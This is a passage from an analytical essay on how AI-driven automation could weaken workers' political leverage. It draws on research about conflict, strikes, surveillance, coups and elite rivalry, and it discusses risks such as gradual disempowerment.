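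Organisers can also reward those who take part. Acemoglu and Robinson note that the Viet Minh, the Communist-led movement that fought the French in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who cooperated, although the party preferred collective farms. In Zimbabwe, former guerrillas told a researcher that they had joined partly to raise their standing in their communities, while people who already had high standing had to be forced.

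Concentrated wealth increases the material rewards of seizing it. In a hypothetical society of 100 people with an average income of 1, the elite gets 90 percent of all income. If ten people seize the elite's income, destroy 40 percent of it and share the rest only among themselves, each gains 5.4, more than five times the average income. If ninety people shared the same 54, each would gain 0.6. A very unequal AI economy might therefore give a small, determined group a much stronger motive to seize wealth than it would give the population at large.

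Mass movements also have trouble making rulers keep their promises, because a government can promise higher payments during protests and break the promise once people have gone home. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why nineteenth-century elites granted the vote rather than simply handing out money. The vote let poorer people defend redistribution after the danger of revolution had passed.

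During the AI transition, many people could still strike, so owners and governments would have a reason to offer them a generous settlement. Once their work was no longer needed, they would permanently lose that leverage and depend on the settlement lasting, so an allowance that parliament could cut in any budget would be a poor one to accept.

### Do idle people fight?

Milanovic's claim that idle people are dangerous in themselves has some logic, because people without work give up less by fighting. Armed conflicts provide a test of this claim, though most have happened in countries much poorer than those leading in AI.

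In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) studied more than 950 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005, during the war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. The world price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003, for reasons that had little to do with the war. In municipalities that grew more coffee, wages and working hours fell more and violence rose more. Guerrilla attacks rose by an additional 18 percent in the average coffee municipality compared with those that grew none, paramilitary attacks by an additional 31 percent and deaths by an additional 14 percent.

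Dube and Vargas checked satellite data and found no shift among coffee farmers to growing coca, the raw material of cocaine. Such a shift might have drawn in armed groups. The more likely explanation is that people had less income to lose by joining an armed group when farm work paid badly.

Oil had the opposite effect. When its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 14 percent in the average oil-producing municipality. Oil employs few people, so a higher price did little to raise wages but gave local governments more revenue for armed groups to fight over. Kidnappings of politicians and other leaders rose as well.

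The Colombian pattern also appears elsewhere, at least for farming. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin combined 46 natural experiments in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2021). Price changes had no effect on conflict on average, because the direction of the effect depended on whether a commodity mainly provided work or loot. Higher farm prices tended to reduce conflict in the regions that produced the crops.

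Evidence from three other wars counts against the idea that unemployment increases violence. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) compared local unemployment with insurgent attacks in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines, using data on almost 150,000 attacks in Iraq alone. When unemployment in a district or province rose, attacks on the government and its allies tended to fall. Attacks that killed civilians showed no clear link with unemployment. The results for individual countries were sometimes borderline, but together they were strong evidence against the idea that attacks rise with unemployment.

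Unemployment might not itself have reduced the violence, since checkpoints and blast walls can both prevent attacks and keep people from getting to work. But Berman and colleagues suggest that poverty may also have made it cheaper to pay informers. An insurgency needs few fighters but relies on a great many neighbours to keep quiet about them, so informers could hurt it more than extra recruits helped.

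These findings are compatible if armed groups in Colombia were short of fighters and those in Iraq were not. But in all four countries somebody had already organised a war, so the studies show how unemployment affects the supply of fighters and informers to existing armed groups. They do not support the idea that unemployed people start a rebellion by themselves.

A transfer economy would resemble an oil region more than a coffee region, because it would produce an enormous income with hardly any workers. People would have much to fight over and no wages to lose. The threat of losing their allowance would deter rebels only if the government could identify them. Poor recipients might inform on rebels for little money. A more generous allowance would raise the price of informers, but the government wouldn't need them if cameras could identify rebels.

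### The power to stop production

Workers can threaten a government without fighting. In April 1893, after the Belgian parliament refused to give all men the vote, workers called a general strike. Within days parliament gave every adult man a vote, but gave extra votes to some men with property or education.

Even a rentier state can be vulnerable to strikes. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers joined the movement against the shah and cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million. They were a tiny part of the population, but the government depended on them for most of its revenue. The shah left the country in January 1979. Huge demonstrations and an army that finally declared itself neutral also helped to bring him down. Still, if machines had run the oilfields, the shah would have kept his oil income.

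Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites in industrial countries accepted public schools, health care and the vote partly because they needed capable workers and wanted to avoid strikes and riots. If AI and robots did the work, elites would lose these reasons, and they would have no material reason to pay for a basic income either. They would depend on ordinary people less than feudal lords did, who were brutal but needed peasants to grow their food.

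Carvalho adds that, in the worst case, rich families might stop selling things altogether. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and its own purchases. If it used the factory to make robots that grew its food and maintained its houses, there would be no sales, wages or profits to tax. This seems easier to prevent than the loss of leverage, since a government with the power to collect taxes could tax the land and the robots directly.

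Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a milder danger that could begin while most people still have jobs. If AI makes incomes more unequal, the rich gain political influence and use it to block redistribution, which widens the gap further. A 2024 summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy*, recommends strengthening unions and giving workers a say in how employers introduce technology, especially in office jobs. This advice depends on timing, because unions can do little for workers once employers no longer need their labor.

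Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies that earn their income from AI would have little reason to invest in people, much as some oil states neglect their citizens. Researchers still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The rich democracies leading in AI are more like Norway in this respect than like the Gulf monarchies, although Norway's government has always needed workers and taxpayers.

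In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond labour. Companies need customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and writers and film studios need an audience. These needs help keep institutions roughly in line with what people want. As AI takes over one role after another, people could lose influence without a coup or any single decision they could protest against. Losses in one area would speed up losses in others, for example if companies that no longer needed workers spent their profits on weakening regulation.

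These arguments all concern an economy that has never existed, so no one can test them directly. They differ less on whether workers would lose leverage than on what would follow. If elites share income mainly because they need workers, the loss would be disastrous. It would matter less if laws, habits and moral convictions also restrain elites, and the table above would then understate the least they would have to pay.

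Some workers would also keep their leverage longer than others. While AI still depended on a few thousand people to maintain power lines, chip factories and data centres, those people could do more damage by striking than any workforce in history. But because they would be so few, their employers could afford to pay them extremely well. These workers might then have little in common with the unemployed and little reason to strike for them.

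### Soldiers, police and cameras

Governments survive large protests if soldiers and police obey orders. In February 1986 the defence minister of the Philippines and a senior general rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos after a fraudulent election. Crowds surrounded the rebels' camps in Manila to protect them, and troops sent to attack did not fire on the crowd. Marcos fled within four days. The crowd and the rebels probably would not have won without each other. Bangladesh's army was also unwilling to shoot protesters in 2024, whereas Bahrain's rulers kept control in 2011 with the help of foreign troops.

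Soldiers may refuse to suppress an uprising because they have relatives in the crowd, resent their own pay or expect the government to fall. Automation could prevent many of these refusals, because a ruler with autonomous drones would need only the loyalty of those who controlled and maintained them. No government has yet used such a force against a mass uprising, so how it would work in practice is a guess.

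The evidence on surveillance is better. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues reported in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after local protests, and that these purchases made later protests less likely. To separate the effect of the technology from other local conditions, they used the weather, since people protest more readily on fine days. Fine weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI than in places where they had bought less.

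This is good evidence that surveillance discourages some protests, but it comes from one country with an unusually capable state. Cantoni and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, note that there is little systematic evidence on how weaker states respond to protest. A companion study by Beraja's team found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years when they had domestic unrest, but it did not show whether the technology works as well in those countries.

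People can protest despite surveillance, even in China. In November 2022, people in several cities demonstrated against the government's strict Covid controls, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police later used phone data to find some of the participants. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, though probably more because of the spread of the virus and the cost of the policy than because of the protests.

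Cameras deter protest by making the risk of taking part more personal. A protester in a crowd of ten thousand used to be almost anonymous. If the police can identify every face, each person has to consider losing a job or, in a transfer economy, an allowance. Cantoni and colleagues describe a less obvious method that also relies on a threat. After ethnic conflict in China, Uyghur men became more likely to get state jobs, which gave them an income they could lose.

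### What people without jobs could still do

The strongest reply to the argument about leverage is that the right to vote does not depend on earning a wage. Pensioners cannot strike but can defend their pensions by voting, and people on an allowance could do the same. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also thinks that economic growth and democratic governments' ability to respond may soften AI's effects in advanced democracies.

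Elites may also support democracy without being threatened. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite gained from wider voting rights in the nineteenth century, because politicians with more voters to please had to offer useful public services, such as clean water, instead of favours to a few. If Lizzeri and Persico are right, owners of AI companies might want to keep elections because they too would benefit from a competent and honest government.

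But votes count only if the losers accept the result. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson point out that democracies usually redistribute more than the regimes they replace, which gives the rich a reason to support a coup. That reason would be much stronger in a transfer economy. If taxes on the owners of AI took half of all income in the economy, ending democracy could more than double what the owners kept.

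German workers stopped a coup in March 1920. Soldiers who wanted to overthrow the new republic occupied Berlin, and the regular army would not fight them. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed in less than a week. Pensioners had no jobs to strike from, so they would have had to rely on the workers to protect their votes. If almost everybody lived as pensioners do, the population could still outvote the owners but might not be able to stop a coup.

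AI could make organising easier as well as riskier. Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence that mobile phones increased protests during economic downturns in Africa and a social network increased them in Russia. An AI system might let a group with no money draft legal complaints, translate appeals and plan a march as well as a professional organisation does. But governments and their supporters could use the same tools. The Russian network also strengthened support for the government, and the rulers of Bangladesh and Iran shut down the internet when protests became dangerous.

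Another weakness of movements that grow quickly online is that they have no leaders to negotiate for them, though this also makes them harder for the police to break up. They may bring a million people into the streets and still get less than a union that can promise to send its members back to work.

Sabotage would also be hard to turn into concessions. A few people can cut power to a city, as the attack in Berlin in January 2026 showed, and data centres need cables, cooling water and substations that are difficult to guard. If the economy depended on data centres, saboteurs could damage it without being workers. But a strike committee can call off a strike in return for a concession, whereas scattered saboteurs can't credibly promise that the attacks will end. They might also lose the sympathy of a public that lived on AI profits.

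### Rival owners

Elites quarrel among themselves, although Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats them as a single player. Goldstone and colleagues found that countries with bitterly divided elites were far more likely to become unstable. In Milanovic's account, the discontented become dangerous when one very rich person recruits them against other very rich people.

Owners of AI would have many things to fight over, including the next power station or government contract. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the industry's heavy investment in fixed assets has made it more eager to influence its regulators. Owners cannot move a data centre abroad if a hostile government taxes or seizes it. An owner who feared that a competitor was about to capture the government might therefore look for allies among voters.

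American politicians are already appealing to people who worry about AI. According to ZNetwork's opinion piece *AI Populism Could Redeem the AI Transition*, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials in May 2026 to study ways of giving workers and citizens a share of capital. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI. So far this is ordinary electoral politics, and it could benefit people, because rivals have to offer voters something to win their support. A divided elite might therefore pay larger allowances than a united one.

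A patron needs a large following only while numbers help him gain power. Followers bring votes in a democracy, and in Manila the crowd protected rebel officers from soldiers who were reluctant to kill civilians. If elections were a sham and autonomous weapons did the fighting, a billionaire who wanted power would gain little from a million unemployed supporters. He would do better to win over the few engineers and officers who controlled the weapons.

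Political conflict could then involve few riots and almost no strikes, but a greater risk than in the past of a sudden coup by a small group. The prize would be larger than any earlier plotters fought for, and fewer people would have to cooperate. Most citizens might learn about the struggle only after it was over, when the winner decided what to do about their payments.

Low unrest would therefore be poor evidence that a transfer economy was safe. In the last row of the table, the elite keeps 90 percent of income and pays no transfers, but the citizens have no reason to revolt because it would leave them no better off. A government could still cite the lack of unrest as proof that they were satisfied.
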